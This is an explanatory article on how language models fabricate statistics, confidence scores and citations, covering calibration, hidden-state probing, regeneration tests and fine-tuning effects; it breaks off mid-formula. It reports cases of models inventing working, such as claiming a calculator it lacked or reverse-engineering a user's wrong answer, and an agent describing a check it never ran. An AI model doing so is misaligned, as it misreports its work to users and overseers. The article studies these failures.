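# Fabricated numerical estimates in AI outputs and their influence on human judgment

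## What counts as a fabricated number

A fabricated number is a figure that a language model presents as fact or as an estimate although it did not come from any source, record or calculation. Language models are programs that continue text, and chat systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Asked for the share of small firms that fail, the odds of winning a lawsuit or the risk of a side effect, such a system can answer with a percentage even when it has no basis for one. A fabricated figure may still happen to be right. Researchers mostly study the problem as part of hallucination, the usual term for plausible but unfounded output. Numbers raise some additional difficulties, partly because readers tend to assume that somebody measured something, and partly because people put numbers directly into budgets, damages claims and risk scores.

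### Numbers without a source before AI

People produced such figures long before computers did. The best-known account is Max Singer's 1971 essay "The Vitality of Mythical Numbers", which The Arizona Skeptic (1992) reprinted in full. At the time, officials and researchers, including the US Attorney General, repeated that heroin addicts in New York City stole property worth $2 billion to $5 billion a year. The claim assumed 100,000 addicts each spending $30 a day, who would need about $1.1 billion a year. Since dealers in stolen goods pay a quarter of the goods' value or less, the addicts would have to steal $4 billion or more.

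Singer instead estimated how much theft there could be. Retail sales in the city were roughly $15 billion, so shoplifters taking 1% would get $150 million. If burglars hit one in five of the city's 2.5 million households and took $200 each time, that added $100 million. Even after adding street robbery and attributing all three kinds of theft entirely to addicts, Singer reached only about $300 million, and thought $250 million more likely. The accepted figure was about ten times too high. Its arithmetic was correct, but it relied on a number of addicts that had no good basis.

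Singer gives a cruder case in a footnote. In the early 1950s, a US Senate committee put the country's annual gambling take at $20 billion. One source had told the staff $12 billion and another $30 billion, and a staff member later explained, "We picked $20 billion as the balance of the two."

GAO's *Intellectual Property*, a 2010 report by the audit agency of the US Congress, covers three later examples. The most quoted was an FBI estimate that counterfeiting costs American businesses $200 billion to $250 billion a year. It came from a 2002 press release, and FBI officials told the auditors that the bureau had no record of any source data or method. The customs agency had a similar figure and circulated a memo in 2009 telling staff to stop using it, but another part of the same department continued to use it. Reuter (1984), in *(Continued) Vitality of Mythical Numbers*, had already offered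 an explanation for why such figures persist: the public expects government to know more than it does, many groups gain from a high figure, almost nobody gains from an accurate one, and policy rarely depends on the exact value.

A language model can make up a new figure for each person who asks, whereas a mythical number has one fixed value and a history that an auditor can check, for example by calling the FBI.

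### How a language model writes a number

A language model takes in and produces text in pieces called tokens, which may be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or a few digits. At each step the model turns the text so far into internal numerical values, called hidden states, and uses them to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, usually a probable one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After the words "the share of adults who own a bicycle is", the model would produce the digits of "42%" by the same procedure as the word "rising".

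*Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) describes how model families split numbers into tokens differently. Alibaba's Qwen models use one token per digit. Newer versions of Meta's Llama and OpenAI's openly released models have a separate token for every number of one to three digits, so 147 is a single token, much as "cat" is. The paper also points out that standard training treats number tokens as unrelated categories. If the training text has 153, a model that favoured 154 gets no more credit than one that favoured 900.

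Looking up a figure is different, because a person or program opens a record and copies what is there. Calculation is different again, because a fixed procedure gives the same output for the same inputs every time. Chat systems can do both if the developer connects them to a search engine or lets them run code. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models of 2025 on adding pairs of numbers up to 100 digits long. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code and usually wrote a short script to do the sum. Its remaining errors occurred when it skipped the script or miscopied the result.

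A model can sometimes calculate without tools. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), four open models got between 98.5% and 100% of simple additions right this way. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) partly explains how. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one internal path estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. Models are less accurate on harder inputs. In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) tested newer models on basic number tasks. GPT-5.4 gave exactly the right answer 77% of the time at familiar number lengths and 40% at longer ones. Gemini 3 scored 85% on the longer numbers when set to reason at length, but used about 21 times as many tokens.

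A model's explanation of how it produced a number is poor evidence of how it did so. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, but researchers saw a different process inside the model. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation of which the researchers found no trace. Their method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so this doesn't prove that no calculation took place. If none did, both the cosine and the claim to have calculated it were fabricated.

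### Four kinds of figure

What it would take to support a number depends on what kind of number it is. The examples here are invented.

| Kind of figure | Example | What would support it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic about the world | "31% of bakeries in Ghent close within three years." | A business register or a survey | Consult the register |
| Probability that an answer is right | "The treaty dates from 1648. I am 90% sure." | A record of how often "90% sure" answers proved right | Mark many such answers |
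| Forecast of an event | "There is a 35% chance that the bridge opens before June." | Data on similar projects and a stated method | Wait, then score many forecasts |
| Result of a calculation | "47 invoices at $238 come to $11,186." | The multiplication | Redo the sum |

The probability in the treaty example is the model's stated confidence, which is the probability it gives, in words or digits, that its own answer is right. A forecast looks similar, but it is about something that has not happened yet, so nobody can check it when the model makes it.

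In practice, the kinds overlap. A chat system might write that 60% of projects like the client's overrun, and that the client's project therefore has a 60% chance of overrunning. The system has used a statistic as a forecast, and if the statistic is fabricated, so is the basis for the forecast.

### Grounded, correct and precise

Grounding is the link between a stated figure and the data, document or calculation it comes from. Provenance is a record of that origin which a third party can check. Neither guarantees that the figure is true.

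Suppose a town library's door counter correctly recorded 41,212 visits last year. A model that copies this number from the library's annual report gives a grounded and correct figure. If the counter had double-counted throughout March, the copied figure would have the same source but be wrong. A model that has never seen the report might write "about 40,000", which is ungrounded but close to the truth if the counter worked. It might instead write "41,187", which is also ungrounded and even closer, but is precise enough to look like an actual count.

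Singer's essay contains a figure that can be cited to a page but is wrong. The version printed in The Arizona Skeptic gives $8 million a year for 800,000 street robberies at $100 each. The correct figure is $80 million, which also fits better with Singer's total of about $300 million.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a plainly ungrounded figure. DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if the date was known, and three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. Asking the same question several times to see which figures change is a regeneration test, and here it showed that the model was guessing. Stable answers are less informative. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, the same model answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. A guess can also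 be right by chance. About one random birthday in 365 will be correct, and a percentage rounded to the nearest five has only 21 possible values.

Researchers disagree about whether such a lucky guess counts as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, which would exclude it, but they note that another common definition is output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue for separating truth from grounding, because output can be true without support from anything the model had access to, and false even when it faithfully repeats the training data. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) applies a grounding test to finance. If the input text contains no absolute quantities, any quantitative claim about the state of things that the input doesn't support counts as a hallucination, even if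 it is true.

Grounding is a better basis than falsehood for defining a fabricated number, although falsehood is easier to test because it requires only an answer key. Under the falsehood definition, a lucky guess counts as a success, even though the same guessing will probably produce an error on the next question. Grounding also has difficult cases. A model that correctly reproduces a census figure from its training data did not fabricate it, because the figure has an origin, but a reader who is given no source cannot tell it from a guess. Outsiders also rarely know what was in the training data; Bang and colleagues had to assume that it included Wikipedia. And a model that repeats the FBI's $200 billion figure is drawing on a real document, but the figure in that document has no known basis.

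How precise a number looks is a separate matter. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that people hear multiples of five as approximations and other numbers as exact, so calling 52 "50" is usually acceptable, but calling 50 "52" can seem misleading. Speakers often round when they don't know the exact value, and listeners pick up on this. A model, however, can add a decimal place without anyone having measured more finely. Ulmer and colleagues warn that numbers from machines can imply unwarranted precision, which is a particular risk for listeners with low numeracy (the ability to understand and use numbers, including probabilities and percentages).

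Calculated results can mislead in a similar way. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave small models 16,991 multiplication problems to solve without tools. One Qwen model got 56% right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. In the invoice example, an error of that size would turn $11,186 into roughly $11,310, which few readers would question. These were small models with a bare prompt, and commercial systems often use a tool for larger calculations.

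### How to score a probability

Unlike the library figure, a single "35% chance" can't be marked right or wrong by whether the bridge opens, so researchers judge many probabilities together. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predictions turn out true. If a model attaches 45% to each of 100 answers, about 45 of them should be correct. Discrimination is how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the thing was true and 0 if not, so a lower score is better.

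Take three imaginary models that answer the same ten questions, each getting the same seven right and three wrong.

| Model | Confidence on the 7 right answers | Confidence on the 3 wrong answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| B | 95% | 85% | 0.219 |
| C | 90% | 20% | 0.019 |

Model A's score is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21. Its calibration is perfect, since 70% of its "70%" answers are right, but its percentages don't show a user which answers to distrust. Model B's percentages separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but it scores slightly worse than A because it gives 85% to answers that are all false. Model C is a little too cautious on both groups but far more useful than A or B. A model that always wrote 50% would score 0.25 regardless of how many answers were right.

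None of these measures requires a source for the individual number. An unsourced probability can still score well over many cases, but a made-up statistic about bakeries cannot score well just because it is stated confidently.

### How to measure a number's influence

To find out how far a figure moves someone, experimenters usually ask for an estimate, show the person some advice, and ask again. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

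weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 40, receives the advice 80 and settles on 60 gives the advice a weight of (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5. Kausel, Ventura and Bonaccio (2019) explain in *Paying due heed to others’ opinions* that 0 means the advice had no effect and 1 means the person adopted it completely. The weight is undefined if the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. A group average of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway to the advice, or that half the group adopted it and the rest ignored it.

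*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pools 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. The weight of advice measures only this movement. Someone who first estimates 40, is advised 80 and revises to 60 scores 0.5, whether the 80 came from a census or was made up. A number can also influence a judgment when nobody offers it as advice. Researchers call this anchoring and measure it separately, with the anchoring index.

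## How a model produces a statistic it does not have

A US government agency publishes county figures for the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue, but few writers have reason to repeat them. If someone asks a language model without web access for the 2019 figure for Atlantic County, New Jersey, it will usually still give one, perhaps "2.1%".

### From the question to the digits

The model first turns the question into hidden states, which also reflect associations from the training text, such as Atlantic County's links with New Jersey, casinos and the coast. Their level of detail depends largely on the model's size and how often the topic appeared in training. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) measured both effects on the recall of scholarly references. On rare topics, small models filled in a standard template with invented details. Recall rose steadily with model size and topic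 frequency, then levelled off. The two factors explained about 60% of the variation in data from 16 models. Recall of county statistics may not follow the same curve.

The wording of the question then narrows the plausible continuations. After "the proportion of mortgages 90 or more days overdue was", ordinary text almost always continues with a small percentage. The model therefore gives a high probability to tokens such as "1" or "2" and very little to "85", and it can do this without any record of the actual rate. If several figures are about equally likely, the software picks one more or less at random.

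How often each digit appears in training text also affects the digits a model makes up. In many collections of numbers, about 30% start with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. *Benford's Curse* (2025) reports a similar skew in a large open collection of training text. When models got a number wrong, the first wrong digit was skewed even more strongly. Removing some of the neurons responsible for the skew corrected some of the errors. A made-up mortgage rate may therefore start with a 1 partly because so many numbers in the training text do.

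Once "2.1%" is in the answer, it becomes part of the text that the model continues. The next sentence might attribute the rate to the county's dependence on tourism. The model wrote that explanation to fit a figure already in the text, even though it sounds like the reason for the figure.

### The Bank of England experiment

Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, compared the figures models write with the information in the models' hidden states. The three work at the Bank of England, but they describe the paper as preliminary and the views as their own. They collected 2019 statistics for 3,142 US counties, 401 German districts, 374 UK districts and 244 EU regions, and 2022 financial data on 1,986 listed US companies. The variables included population, unemployment, burglaries and debt ratios.

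The researchers' main prompt was an unfinished sentence for the model to complete, such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". For the counties and companies, this produced a number almost every time. They also asked ordinary questions and told the model to give its best estimate if unsure. For companies' debt-to-equity ratios, only 79% of those questions got a usable number, partly because the model sometimes refused. They kept the unfinished sentence because it gave the most accurate answers on average.

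They then estimated the same statistics without using the written answer at all. In most of the tests the model was Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable values that training sets). The researchers stopped at the last token of the prompt, just before the model would write its number, and took the 4,096 hidden-state values from the 25th of its 32 layers. To these they fitted a linear model, which gives each value a weight and adds up the results:

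estimate = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆

Here the h's are the hidden-state values, and the fitting procedure chooses b and the w's to bring the estimates close to the official statistics. With so many weights, a linear model could match a few thousand counties by chance, so the procedure penalises large weights. The researchers also tested the linear model only on counties in states that were not used to fit it.

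The main measure for both methods was rank correlation, which is 1 when the estimates put all the counties in the right order and 0 when the estimated order has no relation to the true one.

| Statistic | Written answer | Linear model on hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Population, US counties | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Unemployment rate, US counties | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Mortgages 90 or more days overdue, US counties | 0.41 | 0.71 |
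| Businesses per 100,000 people, US counties | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Government employees per 1,000 people, German districts | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Cost-to-revenue ratio, US companies | −0.03 | 0.61 |
| Price-to-book ratio, US companies | 0.39 | 0.28 |

For common statistics, the written answers were about as accurate as the linear model's estimates or slightly better. Llama gave the exact population of many counties, especially large ones, presumably because those figures appear all over the web. For the other county statistics that the researchers plotted, its written answers clustered on a few values, so many counties got the same figure. Llama usually gave several different values within a state, so these were not simply state averages. The linear model's estimates neither clustered nor reproduced exact values.

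The paper's subtitle, "LLMs know more than they say", is fair if "know" is taken loosely. The hidden states contained information that helped distinguish counties with many overdue mortgages from those with few, and much of it did not appear in the LLM's written estimates. The linear model probably inferred the rate from general facts reflected in the hidden states, such as how poor or rural a county is, so the result doesn't show that the LLM had stored the correct rate. Even with a rank correlation of 0.71, the linear model's estimates for individual counties could have large errors.

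The linear model also had the advantage of learning from real figures. About 50 were enough for it to beat the written answers on nearly every variable, but somebody asking a chatbot about Atlantic County has neither those figures nor access to the hidden states. Buckmann and colleagues also tried training without official figures for the statistic being estimated. Training on other statistics alone usually gave worse results than the written answers. Adding the language model's own written answers as rough training data gave results that beat those answers by 7.2 percentage points on average. Some of the information can therefore be recovered without official figures for that statistic, but simply asking the model does not recover it.

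Letting a model reason at length didn't consistently improve its estimates. The researchers compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with the ordinary model it was built from. The reasoning model used a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, against the ordinary model's 8. It did much better on the three county statistics that the ordinary model handled worst, but showed no reliable gain overall. Its answer about overdue mortgages in Atlantic County shows one reason. It put the national rate at "around 3-4%" in one place and about 1.8% in another, then reasoned that the county's rate was probably somewhat higher. Adjusting a national rate for local conditions is a sensible way to estimate, but the model had guessed the national rate.

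The experiment used only open models, because the leading commercial providers don't give outsiders access to hidden states. The models had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The linear model's average lead was about 16 percentage points for both the 8-billion and the 70-billion model, so it didn't disappear with size in that range. Much larger models probably recall more county statistics outright, but the experiment can't show whether they also leave as much information unused.

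### Why it doesn't just say "I don't know"

Models fabricate statistics partly because of the first stage of training, in which they learn to imitate a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this produces errors even if every sentence in the collection is true. Their clearest case is facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear only once helps estimate how many never appear, and the model has no basis for guessing those. Mortgage rates are a milder case because they follow patterns, so a guess can be better than chance.

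Developers then train the model further, partly to make it admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 5% chance of guessing a statistic correctly. Over 100 such questions, guessing earns about five points and declining earns none. Guessing scores better on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at best. They propose penalizing wrong answers.

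This kind of grading also rewards false precision. In the paper's example, a bluffing student writes "September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn". Likewise, if the answer key has 2.3%, a model that writes "probably between 1% and 4%" may well get no credit, even though its answer is more honest than an exact guess.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but how much it explains about commercial models' behavior is less clear. Companies also train on their own tests and on users' reactions, and the paper doesn't measure how much weight any company gives these. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) provides some experimental support from a small model, Qwen3-8B, which rarely declined to answer until researchers stopped treating "I don't know" as a wrong answer in training. It then declined 55% of the questions in one set.

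Models learn to decline questions they can't answer, but the mechanism can fail. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku by looking for features, which are patterns of internal activity that seem to represent particular concepts. A group of "can't answer" features was apparently active by default whenever a user asked something, and features for familiar people and topics suppressed it. Claude answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unknown person, it apologised and didn't name a sport. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features for Batkin, Claude named a sport apparently at random, in some cases chess.

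The same thing can happen without any interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper that he had no part in writing. Anthropic explains that such errors can occur when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. If statistics work the same way, the riskiest questions would be about obscure details of familiar subjects, such as the staff turnover of a famous company. The researchers didn't test that, and even for names, the features they found explained only part of the behaviour.

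### Invented working

A model can also invent the steps that supposedly led to a number. Lindsey and colleagues report that in the cosine example above, Claude claimed to have used a calculator, although it had no access to one.

In another version of the problem, Claude had to find a cosine and then multiply it by 5. The user claimed to have worked out the final result by hand and got 4. Claude gave the cosine as 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5, then multiplied it by 5 to "confirm" the user's answer. The researchers traced the 0.8 to internal features for the 4 and the 5. When they suppressed those features, Claude became less likely to write 0.8, and when they suggested a different final answer, its working led to that answer instead. On an easier problem, which needed the square root of 64, Claude got 8 whatever the user suggested. The researchers' method gives a satisfying explanation for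 only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose these examples because the method worked on them, so the examples don't show how often this happens. The examples also come from a 2024 model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a case involving an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps. The agent ran on a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and was comparing two historical texts on heredity and environment. In its report, it described a robustness check that used a catalogue of 30 passages from one text and 14 from the other. The researchers found no such catalogue in the code the agent had run, only 21 features, each of which the agent itself had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. An AI grader gave the report full marks without comparing it with the code.

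### Asking the same question again

Users can't inspect hidden states, but they can run a regeneration test. Each repeat needs a new conversation, so that the model can't copy its earlier answer, and the user has to compare the figures claim by claim. Suppose someone asks for a paragraph of statistics on bicycle repair shops in Denmark and gets these (invented) results:

| Run | Shops that close within five years | Repairs per shop per year | What "70%" refers to | Population of Denmark |
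|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 1,900 | Shops with a single owner | 6 million |
| 2 | 27% | 2,400 | Repairs between April and September | 6 million |
| 3 | 44% | 1,200 | Customers who cycle to work | 6 million |

The closure rate and the number of repairs change from run to run, which suggests that the model has no particular value to recall. The population stays the same and is about right. The 70% also appears in every run but belongs to a different claim each time, so a program that only matched digits would wrongly count it as stable.

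Clarethium's *Most AI Numbers Are Fabricated*, published on one practitioner's website about AI experiments, applies this test to longer analyses. In March 2026 the author tested 20 topics on one model, then 10 topics on three models from Google and xAI. Between 77% and 100% of the figures changed from run to run. Two of the models repeated no figures, and most of those the third repeated were common round numbers attached to different claims, like the 70% above. Telling the model to provide evidence and sources didn't make the figures more stable. On xAI's model, 86% changed with a plain prompt and 91% with the most demanding one. The demanding prompt did produce fewer figures, about 10 per thousand words compared with 33 for a moderately structured prompt. Supplying real data had a much larger effect.

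Nobody outside the project has replicated these results. The author also calls the share of changing figures a "fabrication rate", which is too strong, because a model might know several true statistics about a topic and mention different ones each time. In one of the author's own comparisons, nearly half of the unstable figures matched a real source, though the author attributes this to coincidence. A stable figure can also be false if the model has memorised a falsehood. The test is an easy way to find figures that need checking, but it can't replace checking them.

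### Real sources attached to the wrong claims

The Clarethium test also checked 23 claims that the models had credited to named organisations, such as McKinsey and Gallup. Only two were correct: Gartner's estimate that poor data costs organisations $15 million, and the Standish Group's finding that 29% of IT projects succeed. Both are among the most quoted statistics in their fields. The other 21 mostly combined real elements in a way that the source didn't support. The test identified five ways this happened.

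| What went wrong | What the source has | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Real number, different claim | McKinsey: 45%, for a loss of profit over a decade | 45% of firms had disruptions of more than a month |
| Calculation reported as a finding | Gallup: 45% against 39% for stress | Gallup reports 15% higher burnout |
| Plausible detail invented | BCG: a study of 150 firms | A BCG analysis of 1,500 firms |
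| Real statistic, wrong organisation | Gartner: 85% of analytics projects fail | The same figure, credited to McKinsey |
| Scope changed | Standish Group: all IT projects | A finding about migration projects |

The error in the Gallup example is the least obvious. The arithmetic is right, since 45 is about 15% more than 39, but Gallup didn't report the 15% increase and was measuring stress, not burnout. Errors like these are easy to miss because someone who confirms that McKinsey has published a figure of 45% might not check whether McKinsey gave that figure for that claim.

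A sample of 23 from one tester is weak evidence on its own, but a larger study found a related problem. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined 256 numerical claims in 18 papers written by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported claims used real values from the agents' own files, but from the wrong experiment, metric or run. These agents had data, whereas the models in the Clarethium test had none, so the proportions aren't comparable. Unlike a fabricated number, a misattributed one comes from a real record, but a reader who follows the citation still won't find support for the claim.

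### Training that makes models invent more

Companies often adapt a general model to their field by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on specialised examples. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* tests how this affects a model's tendency to invent amounts of money. The researchers fine-tuned one version of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 1,000 examples of financial writing, and another on the same examples plus 500 questions and answers about finance and 2,000 calculation exercises. The original model and both fine-tuned versions then summarised 240 financial texts, half of which contained no absolute amounts.

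An automatic check flagged invented currency amounts in about 5% of the original model's summaries. The rate rose to 82.5% after training on financial writing, and to 90.8% with the questions and calculations added. (The abstract gives 98% for the last figure, which doesn't match the paper's own count of 218 out of 240.)

The researchers conclude that training in numeracy makes fabrication worse. Their detailed results support something narrower.

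| Version | Texts without amounts | Texts with amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.8% | 11.7% |
| Trained on financial writing | 96.7% | 69.2% |
| Trained on writing, questions and calculations | 90.0% | 91.7% |

Training on financial writing caused most of the fabrication. The extra training raised the rate only for texts that already contained amounts, and slightly lowered it for the others. Because the researchers added the questions and calculations together, it's unclear which was responsible. To check whether the quantity of training mattered, they also trained a version on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone. Its rate was lower, at 64.6%, but it often repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, which left it less room to invent anything.

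The fine-tuned models often inserted the same amounts into unrelated summaries. "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of the summaries from the version with calculation training, and "USD 3.3 billion" in 37% of those from the version trained on writing alone. One source text gave 142% growth in Nvidia's data centre revenue but no amounts. The version trained on writing turned this into revenue of $1.3 billion and growth of 13%. A regeneration test wouldn't have caught these figures, because the researchers had set the models to always choose the most probable token, and each would have repeated its invented figures every time.

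The automatic check compares currency amounts in a summary with the source text, but it sometimes flags amounts that the model copied correctly. This happened mostly with the original model, which the check flagged on 14 of 40 excerpts from real company filings that contained amounts. Two people reviewed a sample of summaries and found that the check had wrongly flagged 13% of the clean ones and missed about 1% of those with invented amounts. The original model's true rate of inventing amounts is therefore probably below 5%, and the effect of fine-tuning is, if anything, larger than it looks. A second check, for large numbers without a currency sign, missed almost half of the cases that the reviewers found. A third, for vague claims such as "debt remained stable", often flagged accurate paraphrases.

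The effect is too large for these errors to explain. But it comes from one small model and mostly artificial training examples, and larger models might hold back more after the same training.

### What web search changes

Many chat systems can now look up a statistic, which helps a good deal. *HalluHard* (2026) tested leading models from around the start of 2026 on conversations about law, research, medicine and coding. With web search, the average hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 60% to 30%, and that of GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode fell from 54% to 38%. Claude's rate dropped from 86% to 29% on medical guidelines but rose slightly on coding, as did GPT-5.2's on legal cases. The test was deliberately hard and counted false claims of every kind, so these rates don't show how often models invent statistics in everyday use.

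*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) studied a task closer to ordinary professional work. It examined investment reports by "deep research" agents, which search the web and cite what they find, and could not verify 10% to 20% of the claims from the citations given. One report dated the end of a UK competition authority investigation into Amazon to February 2024, but the page it cited gave 3 November. Another correctly put Synopsys's purchase of Ansys at $35 billion, but cited a web page that apparently never existed, based on the researchers' check of an internet archive.

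Search works best when an official figure exists and is easy to find. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026), an agent with web search estimated US economic growth for the first quarter of 2026. Its answers ranged from 2.1% to 2.3% before the official release, and afterward it reliably gave the official figure of 2.0%. A search for a statistic like Atlantic County's overdue mortgages may well find nothing, and Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading then still rewards a guess.

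## How a model produces a confidence score

When a chat system writes "The treaty dates from 1648. I am 95% sure", it produces the 95 in the same way as the 1648, one token at a time. The question, any reasoning and the answer that come before the score all affect which number the model produces. If the reasoning went back and forth between two dates, a lower score may become more probable. But the model doesn't look up how often its earlier answers to similar questions were right.

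### Two other measures of certainty

A developer can also read the probability the model computed for the tokens of its answer, or regenerate the answer several times and count how often the results agree. The three measures can differ considerably for the same question, as in this invented example.

| Measure | How to get it | Result for "1648" |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask the model how sure it is | 95% |
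| Token probability | Read the probability of the answer's tokens | 62% |
| Agreement | Ask ten times in new conversations | 7 answers out of 10 |

For a short answer with no reasoning before it, token probability and agreement between repeated attempts should be close, because the software normally uses those probabilities to pick each answer. They can differ a lot after a page of reasoning. Once the text contains "so the treaty must date from 1648", the model will give "1648" a probability near 100%, although a new attempt might lead to 1658. Neither token probability nor agreement directly measures whether an answer is true.

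Stated confidence is the easiest of the three to obtain. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that some providers don't give access to token probabilities and that measuring agreement requires generating many answers, whereas any chat system can write a score in a single reply. They also cite earlier research in which stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probability did, in models without special training.

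Confidence expressed in words has a similar weakness. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), Eikema, Ilia and colleagues compared hedges such as "possibly" with agreement across repeated answers in three open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. On their scale, 1 means the hedges match the agreement and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. With an ordinary prompt the models scored 0.52 or 0.53, mostly because they stated everything without hedging. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the scores only to between 0.55 and 0.59.

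The researchers then trained the models on their own answers, adding a hedge to each based on how many of the repeated answers were consistent with it. An answer consistent with about half of the others got "possible", and one consistent with more than 90% got "certain". This raised the scores to as much as 0.79, while the largest model's accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. Such hedges would give users a better idea of how much a model's answers vary, but a mistake the model made consistently would still be labeled "certain".

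### Scores near the top of the scale

Wang and colleagues studied scores from reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They gave three small open models from different developers a large set of maths questions, ten times each, and asked for a confidence score between 0 and 1 after every answer. Most of each model's scores fell on a few high values, and fewer than 5% of responses had a score below 0.5. The pattern was much the same for right and wrong answers.

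One of these models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, averaged 59% correct on eight maths benchmarks, with an expected calibration error of 34 percentage points. Researchers calculate this error by sorting answers into bands by stated confidence, finding the gap in each band between average confidence and the percentage of correct answers, and averaging the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

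Wang and colleagues measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A result of 50% means the scores do not separate right answers from wrong ones. Qwen3-8B reached 72% on the maths benchmarks and 66% on eight benchmarks of general questions.

### Why rewarding accurate scores isn't enough

The obvious remedy is to train the model to give better scores. Developers can do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a question, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. An existing method called RLCR uses this reward:

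reward = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and c is the stated confidence. The first term rewards a right answer. The second term is the answer's contribution to the Brier score, so it penalises confidence in wrong answers and doubt about right ones.

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right on a question. The table shows what it earns if it reports a confidence score of 0.95 and if it reports the accurate score of 0.40.

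| | Confidence 0.95 | Confidence 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 0.9975 | 0.64 |
| Answer is wrong | −0.9025 | −0.16 |
| Average, if right 40% of the time | −0.1425 | 0.16 |

The accurate score earns about 0.30 more on average, and no other value of c does better. A model also can't gain by answering wrongly on purpose, since a wrong answer earns at most 0 and a right one earns at least 0.

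The trouble is that training can only reward scores that the model actually writes. Wang and colleagues prove that the push towards a particular score is

push = π × (u − J)

where π is how often the model currently writes that score, u is the average reward the score earns, and J is the average reward over all scores. In the example, suppose the model writes 0.40 once in a thousand answers and 0.95 the rest of the time. The push towards 0.40 is then 0.001 × (0.16 + 0.1422), or about 0.0003. If the model wrote each score half the time, the push would be about 0.076, which is 250 times stronger. The better score earns a higher reward in both cases, but in the first case the model hardly ever tries it. With eight answers per question, as in the researchers' experiments, a one-in-a-thousand score would turn up for fewer than 1% of questions.

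The limited range also restricts how low the Brier score can go. If a model is right 40% of the time on a question and states 0.40, its expected score is 0.24. If the lowest value it writes is 0.80, its best expected score is 0.24 + (0.80 − 0.40)², or 0.40.

Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR improved its calibration on the training questions, but its confidence scores became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model switched between a few values it commonly used until its scores matched its average accuracy. After training, it answered 91% of questions correctly on one maths benchmark and 52% on a harder one, but its average confidence differed by only about 10 points between them.

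RLCR did raise the separation from 72% to 82% on average across the eight maths benchmarks, but only from 61% to 62% on the harder benchmark just mentioned.

### CalibSFT

Wang and colleagues' remedy, called CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the whole scale before reinforcement learning begins. It starts by having the model answer each training question 50 times. Each answer then gets a target score halfway between the model's success rate on the question and that answer's own result, which counts as 1 or 0:

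target = 0.5 × success rate + 0.5 × z

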